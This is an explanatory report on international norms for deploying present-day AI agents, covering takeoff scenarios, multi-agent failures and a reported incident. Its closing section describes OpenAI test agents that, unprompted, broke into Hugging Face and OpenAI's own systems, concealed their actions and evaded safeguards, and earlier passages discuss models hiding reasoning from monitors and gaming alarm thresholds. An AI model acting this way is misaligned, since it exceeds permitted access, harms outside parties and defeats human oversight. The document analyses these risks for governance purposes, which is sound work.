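# International norms for the cautious deployment of current autonomous AI agents

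## What AI agents are and what an international norm is

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a company account, with limited human direction. For example, an agent can book a flight that a chatbot could only suggest. Most widely used agents are recent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents and found that developers had released or substantially upgraded 24 of them in 2024 and 2025.

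An international norm is an expectation about conduct that governments or companies in several countries share. It usually has no legal force, but any of them can cite it when another breaks it. Such norms already cover how states should behave in cyberspace. AI agents have become candidates for similar norms because they do much of their work online, where a mistake or an attack in one country easily reaches systems in another.

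### How an agent works

The core of most current agents is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. By itself, the model cannot act on other systems. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists what developers add to turn a model into an agent. They write standing instructions about its role and limits, and may give it a memory of earlier work. They usually train the model to set out a plan, and they connect it to tools that write to files, control devices or make payments. Protocols, which are common message formats, let the agent exchange information with those tools and with other agents.

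An ordinary program connects these parts in a loop. It sends the model the goal, the instructions and a record of everything so far. The model outputs the next step, often a request in a fixed format to use a tool, such as one that reads a table or opens a web page. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is complete, a preset limit on time or spending runs out, or a person intervenes. Nobody has to write the sequence of steps in advance. Older automated systems followed known rules, so their operators could largely predict what they would do. Current agents are harder to predict, and researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) point out that the same input does not necessarily produce the same output each time.

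How much an agent can change depends on its permissions as well as its model. IMDA distinguishes an agent's range of actions from its autonomy. The range of actions depends on whether the agent's tools reach only a sealed test environment (a sandbox), the company's internal systems or outside services, and on whether it can only read data or also alter it. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent, rather than a person, decides when and how to act. At the low end of IMDA's scale, a person approves every step. Further up, a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the top, a person only observes and may audit the record afterwards.

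A deployer can set these two controls separately. An agent that searches a public database without supervision can do little damage, and an agent with access to a bank account may be tolerable if a clerk confirms each transfer. The first control is harder to apply to agents that operate a whole computer through its screen and keyboard, because they can take any action that a person at the same machine could.

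There is no agreed line between a chatbot with a few extra functions and an agent. Staufer and colleagues drew one for their index by requiring four properties. A system had to do most of a task without continuous input from the user, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool uses of its own, change things on a computer as well as read them, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks.

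### An order for parts

Suppose a pump manufacturer in Germany buys bearings from a supplier in South Korea and uses an AI agent to handle routine orders. The purchasing manager tells the agent to keep six weeks of bearings in stock and to ask her before spending more than €5,000. The agent checks the stock database and finds 400 bearings. The factory uses 150 a week, so six weeks' supply is 900 and the agent needs to order 500. It opens the supplier's website, finds a price of €14 per bearing and calculates a total of €7,000. Because that is over the limit, it sends the manager a request for approval. After she approves it, the agent fills in the order form, pays from the company account and enters the expected delivery in the database.

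This order involves four parties. The **developer**, in this case a company in the United States, trained the model behind the agent. The **deployer** is the manufacturer, which put the agent to work and gave it a database login and a means of payment. The **user** is the manager who set the goal. When a private person runs an agent at home, they are both user and deployer. The supplier's website and the bank are **outside services**, which the agent acts on but whose owners had no part in setting it up. There may also be a fifth party, a company that packages the model into a business product, since 13 of the 30 agents in the index are platforms for automating office work.

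The order also crosses more borders than the manager is likely to notice. Her instructions and the stock figures may travel to a data centre in a third country, where the model runs. The order and the money go to South Korea. Staufer and colleagues found that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI, so the supplier may not know that software placed the order. If the agent misreads the stock table and orders 5,000 bearings, it is unclear who must pay. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) lists among the open legal questions whether an agent's actions bind the user who instructed it and how courts should divide liability for harm among users, developers and intermediaries. German and Korean courts may answer these questions differently.

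A mistake of this kind can also spread. In IMDA's example, one agent in a supply chain produces a false inventory figure, and the agents after it reorder too much or too little. In the bearings case, the Korean supplier might also have an agent, which would treat the inflated order as real demand and buy steel to match.

Developers are far more concentrated than deployers. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. An earlier edition of the index covered 67 agents, and AI Frontiers reports that 67% of their developers were in the United States and 12% in China. Deployers and the people their agents affect can be anywhere.

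To deploy software ordinarily means to move it from development and testing into a setting where it does real work. The pump manufacturer deploys its agent when it connects the live account, not while the agent is practising on a copy of the stock database with a dummy payment card. Deployment is therefore different from the release of a model, which a developer does once and which thousands of deployments may follow. A developer that sets an agent to work on its own systems has also deployed it, even though there is no customer.

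### What agents can do at the end of 2026

The best-known measure of agents' ability is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR establishes how long each of a set of software tasks takes a human expert, then runs agents on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. An agent with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert an hour, however long the agent itself runs.

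*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest measurement, dated 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. In 2025, the SIPRI researchers cited a doubling time of seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. If the current pace held, a norm that took two years to negotiate would apply to agents that could complete tasks about a hundred times longer than agents could when negotiations began.

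There are two reasons not to read the trend so literally. Faisal notes that the human times for the newest tasks are mostly estimates. Doublings also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for an AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

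The larger doubt is about the kind of work METR tested. Its original tasks have answers that a computer can check, and agents do less well on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes one of the new tests, in which models designed evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, though the newest models came close to the required standard and models from a year earlier were clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two strongest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

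Figures from inside the AI companies are lower as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives data on how its own staff use agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents finish 46% of the research tasks that staff delegate to them and that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) asked what task length agents can manage with 80% reliability inside OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports his answers as about 16 and 9 minutes, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. Naam concludes that the charts mislead. But the charts may be accurate for tidy tasks, while research at an AI company is untidy, in which case both sets of numbers would be right about different work.

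In the bearings order, counting stock and filling in a form are checkable tasks that current agents should do well. Deciding whether a cheap new supplier is trustworthy takes judgment, and the evidence that agents can do this well is much weaker. Even so, in a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, which Staufer and colleagues cite, 62% of respondents reported that their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. A norm would therefore have to cover agents that can already carry out long chains of actions unattended but still fail often enough that people need to plan for the failures.

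### From norm to treaty

Governments and companies can write a rule for agents in several forms, which differ in who adopts them and what happens to those who ignore them. The table shows one rule, that a person should approve large payments, in five of these forms.

| Form | Who adopts it | Whom it binds | The payment rule in this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Governments, companies or both, by statement or by settled practice | Nobody in law | Deployers should have a person approve large payments |
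| Technical standard | Standards bodies and industry groups | Those who choose it, or whom a law or contract obliges to use it | A common format for the approval request and for the record of who approved it |
| Political declaration | Governments together, often at a summit | The signatories, politically but not legally | Signatories will promote human approval of high-stakes actions |
| National law | A legislature or regulator | People and companies within its jurisdiction | A deployer that skips the approval pays a fine |
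| Treaty | States, by signing and ratifying | The states that join | Each state must pass a law that requires approval |

Norms, technical standards, political declarations, binding laws and treaties all exist in neighbouring fields. The United Nations has voluntary norms for how states use information technology. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published for connecting agents to tools, works as a technical standard. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged the risks of advanced AI, is a political declaration. The EU's AI Act is binding law in its member states, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a treaty. A rule need not pass through these forms in order, from norm to treaty. A declaration may restate an existing norm, and a law may require companies to follow a standard that engineers wrote years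 before.

Turning a norm into a treaty between states also adds less enforcement than it might seem to. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues that existing international law already applies to agents. States may not use them to violate another state's sovereignty, and arguably must take care that agents on their territory do not harm people abroad. But no central body enforces these duties, and political divisions often stop the UN Security Council from acting. A state is usually responsible only for harm it could have foreseen, which is hard to establish for agents because their behaviour is hard to predict. International law does not cover companies, and their human rights commitments are voluntary. Courts and fines come mostly from national law.

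A norm can be useful even without enforcement because it sets expectations. If German and Korean firms both assume that a person has approved any large order, the supplier can ship the bearings without calling to check. A norm could also make the duty of care between states more concrete, since a government has trouble showing that it took reasonable care over agents when nobody has described what that involves.

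A norm also provides wording for laws and contracts, whose drafters prefer to start from text that others have accepted. IMDA's guide for organisations is voluntary, but its recommendation that people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions is specific enough for a buyer to copy into a purchase agreement, which a court can enforce. The Partnership on AI's policy paper *AI Agents & Global Governance* adds that companies have a motive to respect global rules, because doing so earns them the trust of users, investors and regulators.

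Finally, a norm helps customers, journalists and other governments notice departures, because it gives them a standard to compare conduct with. This works only if they can see the conduct. Staufer and colleagues could find no public information for 135 of the index's 240 entries on safety, and only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. A norm also cannot compensate the manufacturer for 4,500 unwanted bearings, or restrain a company that does not mind being exposed.

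Anyone drafting or judging such a norm therefore faces two questions. Would countries and companies gain from shared norms on deploying the agents that exist now, whether AI progresses gradually (a slow takeoff) or the danger comes from many agents interacting (distributed-agent risk)? If so, what should those norms be?

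## Whether deployment norms help under slow takeoff and distributed-agent risk

A norm on deploying today's agents can prevent serious harm only if deployment is one of the steps that lead to that harm. Deployment is such a step in both slow takeoff and distributed-agent risk. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems change the world before very powerful ones exist, and people decide at each stage how much to hand over to AI. In distributed-agent risk, deployers decide which agents can reach each other. It is harder for such a norm to help in a fast takeoff, because AI becomes very powerful so quickly that institutions have little time to respond, and the decisive step may take place inside one company.

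### Slow takeoff

Harm in a slow takeoff would build up through five steps:

1. Developers release somewhat better agents every few months.
2. Deployers find them useful and give them more access and less supervision.
3. The agents sometimes fail, at first with small consequences, and people either learn from the failures or ignore them.
4. Organisations rearrange their work around the agents and lose the staff and skills they would need to do without them.
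5. Much stronger agents take over the same accounts and permissions. A mistake, an attack or a goal that the developer did not intend can then do damage that nobody can easily undo.

A deployment norm can do little about the first step. It can address the second by limiting access, the third by getting failures reported, and the fourth by keeping deployments reversible. The German pump manufacturer's agent, for example, must ask before spending more than €5,000. After a year without trouble, the manager raises the limit to €50,000. Later she stops checking, and eventually the company closes its purchasing office. A norm that applied only when a company installs a new agent would cover none of these changes. It would have to apply again whenever a deployer widens an agent's permissions or puts a stronger model behind the same account.

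The case for starting early rests on four expected benefits, some stronger than others. One is that lessons from weak agents carry over to strong ones, which is most plausible for controls outside the model. For example, an agent cannot lose €50,000 from an account that holds €5,000, however clever it is, although a cleverer agent might persuade the manager to add money.

Lessons about how agents behave are more fragile. Developers can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before acting. But OpenAI found in November 2026 that as models' basic training improves, they get better at complex reasoning without writing it out, according to *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. OpenAI had already seen its GPT-6 Astra model become somewhat harder to monitor in this way. A norm that relied on written reasoning alone could therefore fail just as agents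 became dangerous.

Deployment norms would also create institutions before anyone needs them. Investigators, agreed report formats and contacts in other governments take years to establish, and starting after a serious incident would be too late. But a slow takeoff might change the economy and politics so much that bodies designed in 2026 are no longer suitable. An office with a general job, such as receiving reports and calling its counterpart abroad, should stay useful longer than a detailed rule about one kind of software.

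The third benefit, early warning from small incidents, has a precedent in finance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) includes the flash crash of 6 May 2010 among its cases. Automated trading helped push US share prices down steeply, and prices recovered most of the loss within the hour. The following month, regulators approved automatic pauses in the trading of individual stocks. Regulators could act because the crash was public and exchanges had the power to halt trading. A company whose agent deletes a customer's records can often keep quiet. Each year without a known disaster then makes people who warn about agents look alarmist, even if failures are happening. Small incidents give warning only if people outside the company hear of them, so this benefit depends on a norm more than the other benefits do.

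The least plausible assumption is that dependence on agents will stay reversible. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that agents may follow the pattern of electricity and information technology. Companies first paid to reorganise, which lowered their measured productivity, and made large gains later. A company that has reorganised around agents has little reason to go back. A norm could call for deployers to keep and rehearse a manual procedure. That is reasonable for a hospital or a power grid, but few ordinary businesses will pay every year for a purchasing office they do not use.

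One leading team's care might be enough in a fast takeoff, but a slow one gives many developers time to reach each level of ability. Some of them publish open-weight models that anyone can download and run, and each new project is another chance for a mistake. A norm will not restrain the least careful developers. But with so many developers, a company's private rules are also inadequate, because its own caution does not protect it from everyone else's agents.

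Caution can also prevent the small failures that people could learn from, for example if deployers confine every agent to a test environment. This is a good argument against norms that discourage deployment in general. It is a weaker one against a norm that limits the stakes and requires records, because a thousand companies that logged their agents and gave them small budgets would learn more than ten thousand that recorded nothing.

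### Failures among interacting agents

Distributed-agent risk can arise without anyone building a dangerous agent. Many organisations deploy agents of ordinary ability, which use common protocols to trade, exchange information and delegate work. These agents react to one another faster than people can follow. Together they may produce a result that no deployer chose, and each deployer sees only its own part. A norm could cover the connections between agents, the records needed to see their combined activity, and the means of stopping that activity.

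Hammond and colleagues divide the failures by the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways to reach it. The researchers demonstrated this with two GPT-3.5 models that had to clear the road for an emergency vehicle, one trained on the US convention of pulling over to the right and the other on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

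Miscoordination is the easiest problem for a norm to address, because a shared convention solves it directly. It may also be the shortest-lived, since Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to decline as models get better at communicating and at predicting each other, except where there is no time to communicate.

They use "conflict" to mean more than fighting. Agents with different but overlapping goals are in conflict when they reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. One example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Each user gains a little, but if everyone does it, the booking system stops working.

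In GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues, language models share a lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. The best of the 15 models tested in 2024 kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Newer models may do better, but greater ability does not remove the motive to take more than a fair share, and Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict could get worse as agents become more capable. A norm could, for example, limit how many reservations an agent may hold at once, but the agents' owners would still have conflicting interests.

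The remaining type, collusion, is cooperation where people want competition. Tomašev and colleagues point to economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by watching the market, without communicating directly. A rule against agents discussing prices would not catch this. Someone would have to examine the prices themselves, across companies that do not normally share data with each other.

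Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely: information that only some agents have, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising feedback, commitment and trust problems, emergent agency, and security weaknesses specific to groups of agents. Network effects matter especially for current agents. Errors can spread along a chain, as in the bearings order, and agents built on the same model may make the same error at once. Nearly all prominent agents run on models from three companies, so a buyer that uses several agents to check one another may get less protection than it expects.

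### Patchwork AGI

Emergent agency, in which a group of agents acquires abilities or goals that no member has, is the most speculative of these conditions. Tomašev and colleagues develop one version, arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could first appear as a network of weaker agents with complementary skills. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis and define AGI as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will first appear as a single model that its developer can test before release.

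Their example is a financial analysis report that none of the four agents involved could have produced alone. Agent A, the coordinator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to find trends in them. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

They expect such networks mostly for economic reasons. The strongest model is too expensive for most jobs, so companies buy cheaper, specialised agents, and protocols such as the Model Context Protocol make those agents easy to connect. If connecting them cost almost nothing, the networks could spread faster than safeguards are built. The change to a patchwork AGI might be gradual, or sudden if someone introduced a much better coordinating program. People could also be part of the network, doing narrow jobs for agents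 that set the goals.

The example is already out of date, because a strong agent at the end of 2026 can search, read filings, run code and write a summary by itself. As single models become more general, they leave fewer gaps for a network to fill, which weakens the hypothesis. But a network of stronger agents can also attempt harder work than a network of weak ones. No one has shown that a patchwork AGI exists, and the paper presents its framework as preparation for a future network.

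Recognising one would be difficult because it might not arrive at a single moment. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that regularly solve tasks no member can solve alone, across many kinds of thinking. They would track the hardest tasks the best groups can complete and how quickly new combinations of agents produce new abilities. Another sign would be a stable, closely connected cluster within the network, which they call an "intelligence core". Sudden jumps in ability would be more worrying if the group was also accumulating resources.

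No company could check for these signs using only its own records. The coordinator might belong to a bank in London, the search agent to a firm in California and the code agent to a contractor in Bangalore. Investigators could reconstruct the group only if all three companies kept compatible logs and could tell which agent had acted for whom. A norm could require both long before anyone agreed on what level of collective ability counts as dangerous.

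Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence. The primary layer is market design, the rules under which agents deal with one another. Agents would trade in an environment with controlled connections to the outside world, and each would carry a cryptographic identifier tied to a legal owner. An agent could use only the tools its registered role requires. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity became abnormal. An agent might also have to put down a deposit, which it would lose for malicious or negligent conduct.

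The second layer, baseline agent safety, sets entry requirements for each agent. An agent must resist malicious instructions, run inside its own restricted environment and stop when an authorised person tells it to, including any work it has passed to others. The third layer is monitoring and oversight, in which automated systems watch the whole market, independent people have the authority to intervene, and testers attack groups of agents as well as single ones. The fourth layer is regulation, which includes liability, standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power and international agreements that leave no safe haven for dangerous agents.

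The argument for layering safeguards is that one can catch what another misses. If each of the four layers missed one dangerous event in ten, and their failures were unrelated, only one event in 10,000 would get past them all. If all four relied on the same faulty log, as many as one in ten could. The real number is unknown, but a norm that only requires more safeguards with the same weakness adds little protection.

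The first layer also fits current agents badly because it assumes a market separate from the open internet, where agents already work. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that each connection to the real world gives the market value but could also let harm escape. Human approval at those connections could also fail if agents sent more requests than people could read.

They recommend keeping the triggers for monitoring alarms hidden, as financial auditors do, because agents may learn to stay just below any fixed threshold. A public norm that specified the triggers would reveal them, but it could still require deployers to monitor for sudden bursts of activity and let them choose the exact trigger.

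Identifiers, narrow permissions, logs and a reliable way to stop an agent do not require a separate market, and deployers could adopt them now. These measures would also help with ordinary miscoordination and collusion, so there is still a case for them if the patchwork AGI hypothesis is wrong.

### Fast takeoff

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, described a fast takeoff in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. In his scenario, it begins when AI can do all the intellectual work of an AI company's researchers. The chips that trained the model can then run a huge number of copies of it, giving the company the equivalent of many more researchers than the hundreds it had. Davidson thought it possible, though far from certain, that software progress would become ten times faster. At the rate of improvement he cited, that would make training about 10,000 times more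 efficient in a year.

Whether such a burst sustains itself depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find. In Davidson's simplified example, one AI researcher takes three months to write three papers, which double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, they finish in two months, and progress accelerates. If it takes eight, they need four months, and progress slows. In general, progress accelerates when each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

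Davidson cited data on image-recognition software that put *r* slightly below 2, but the data were noisy and may not apply to general AI. He thought the strongest objection was a shortage of computing power for experiments. If a test takes weeks to run, a million AI researchers waiting for the result will not get it any sooner. He still did not think this ruled the scenario out, since the researchers might find ways to learn from smaller tests.

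Deployment norms could apply in this scenario because a company's internal use of agents is also deployment. They could cover what agents may change in the company's own research, who reviews the agents' work and what records the company keeps. A norm that covered only customers, payments and outside services would have no effect here, since nobody in the scenario sells an agent or connects one to a bank.

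Outsiders would struggle to check how much AI is speeding up a developer's research. METR had far more access than outsiders normally get for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the basis for them on trust.

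### AI as a normal technology

Some researchers doubt that either kind of takeoff is the right starting point. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. They present this view as a description of current AI, a forecast for the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

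Their forecast depends on distinguishing three stages that run at different speeds: inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it. In slides of the same title, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and argues that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. Current agents' weak results on tasks that require judgment fit this view. A hospital also has to retrain staff, change procedures and settle who is responsible before an agent can do much there, and a better model does not shorten that work by much.

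If this is right, governments have more time than the capability charts suggest, and broad restrictions would delay benefits for little gain in safety. *AI as Normal Technology* favours policies that reduce uncertainty and make society resilient, so that it can absorb failures and recover. For agents, this could mean payments that a bank can reverse, backups that an agent cannot delete, and staff who can take over.

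Much of a cautious deployment norm would serve the same purpose. Incident reports reduce uncertainty, and spending limits make a failure easier to survive. The disagreement would be over rules that prevent most people from using capable agents. Even as an objection to those rules, the view has limits, since a review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that the argument does not extend to laws on harms that AI already causes.

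Even when agents spread slowly on average, they spread faster where work is already digital than where it involves patients or machinery. AI companies are probably the quickest adopters. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks in October 2026, double the share in March. Agents could therefore remain a minor presence in most of the economy while they speed up the research that produces stronger agents.

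### Whether progress is still slow

The best new evidence on speed is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which Pachocki (2026) published on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Researchers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each piece that actually came next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so a lower loss means better prediction.

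OpenAI's test text came from its own code. According to 虎嗅网, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models below 0.8 showed transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and at about 0.76 they began solving one open mathematical problem after another. Pachocki expects that another such change could come between 0.70 and 0.68, though nobody knows what it would be. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki also warned that AI's contribution to research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027.

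*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the record, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

This does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. The pseudonymous *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the steep line reflects catching up. The test set was also small. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement,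 but expresses doubt about it.

Pretraining loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Loss can therefore stay flat while agents improve a great deal, as it largely did at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025.

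Broader measures show a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. The index has no break in 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from longer outputs.

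*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's own help with research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread opened in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist instead suggests that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic may have gone through the same change a year later. In that case, the speedup would be a one-time gain that would not keep compounding, as gains from AI-assisted research could.

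The evidence supports a real acceleration, perhaps twofold on broad measures, though its cause is disputed. "Slow takeoff" still fairly describes the order of events, since ordinary companies already use agents well short of the most powerful imaginable AI, but it is a poor guide to how much time remains. A norm that needs five years of negotiation relies on the most relaxed reading of these figures. Drafters would do better to start with measures that companies can adopt within months and set a date for revising them.

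They would also need a measure that covers the laboratories. Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and that no developer cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI has reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's loss curve. He supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One danger is that developers would turn to reinforcement learning, which the limit would not count. Such limits would govern how developers build models, so they would complement a deployment norm but could not replace it.

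| Risk model | What a deployment norm could change | What it could not change |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | How quickly deployers widen access, whether outsiders learn of small failures, and whether critical services can still work without agents | How fast developers build stronger models, or what deployers who reject the norm do |
| Failures among interacting agents | Shared conventions, compatible logs, and the ability to trace and stop agents | The conflicting interests of the agents' owners |
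| Patchwork AGI | Which agents can connect, what they can reach, and whether investigators can see the group as a whole | Whether general ability emerges from the group, or the lack of a tested threshold for danger |
| Fast takeoff | Permissions, review and records for agents that developers use in their own research, if the norm covers internal use | The speed of a research breakthrough, or developers' wish to keep the evidence secret |
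| AI as a normal technology | How well organisations learn from failures and recover from them | The slow work of reorganising hospitals, companies and public offices around AI |

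## What present-day agents have done

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, although nobody had told them to. This is probably the best-documented case of agents causing harm that no person intended. Hackers have also deliberately used agents in attacks, and in some experiments teams of agents did worse than a single agent.

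### The Hugging Face intrusion

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test. At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined what happened between 7 and 13 July. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents took part in the intrusion. Earlier accounts had mentioned one or two agents. The agents had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems, in activity dating back to May. OpenAI's safeguards failed to contain the agents or to alert its staff in time.

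Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the peak, and it announced this on 21 July.

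The known damage was small. In an early statement reported by Scientific American, Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. It had found no sign of changes to the models it offers the public, but was still checking whether the breach affected partner or customer data. The agents never copied themselves to other computers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the models kept running on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could in principle still have switched them off.

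This is only indirect evidence about the agents that customers use. One of the two models was a research prototype, and the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not yet been released. OpenAI said publicly that neither had the safeguards it puts on released models, and that some of the agents could reason for far longer than its products allow.

The incident also complicates the drafting of a deployment norm, because OpenAI had not deployed these agents in the ordinary sense. It was testing them in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. A norm that applied only after release would not have covered the incident, and one that covered a developer's internal use but exempted tests might not have either. To cover it, a norm would have to apply to any agent that could reach real systems, however its developer classified the activity.

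The harm crossed from one company to another within the same country. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) notes that a Chinese open-source model helped with the defence. But the attack did not depend on Hugging Face being American. If the same agents had broken into a company in Seoul, its staff would have had to work out that the intruder was software, find the developer and get an answer from abroad. Even with all its records to hand, OpenAI needed a week to identify its own agents.

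The intrusion gave some of the early warning that a slow takeoff is supposed to allow. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", gave outside researchers access to about 1,300 agent transcripts, and promised better isolation and monitoring. But outsiders learned of the incident because it had a victim outside OpenAI. The agents had already been compromising OpenAI's own systems for weeks, and if they had stopped there, the public might have heard nothing.

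Hundreds of agents joined a shared effort that OpenAI had not set up and passed on what they found, so each had more to work with than it would have had alone. This is evidence for part of distributed-agent risk, but it differs considerably from what the patchwork AGI hypothesis describes. All the agents came from one developer and ran in one research environment, and that developer could stop them all, which nobody could do in an open market of agents.

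### The UN panel and its critics

On 21 September 2026, the United Nations published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first thematic brief from its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal that conflicts with what people want (misalignment), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

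The press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) gives two lessons the panel drew. The immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better security would address the first problem but might not address the second, since an agent that can model a safeguard may be able to plan around it.

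The panel found that a local failure could spread across organisations and countries, and that no single company or government sees enough incidents to spot all the new patterns. The second finding is more useful to people drafting international norms, because it gives governments a reason to pool information even if each can police its own companies.

The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it also refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign of safety. It offered options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power without recommending any. Citing the brief as a forecast of catastrophe or an endorsement of a particular rule goes beyond what the panel said.

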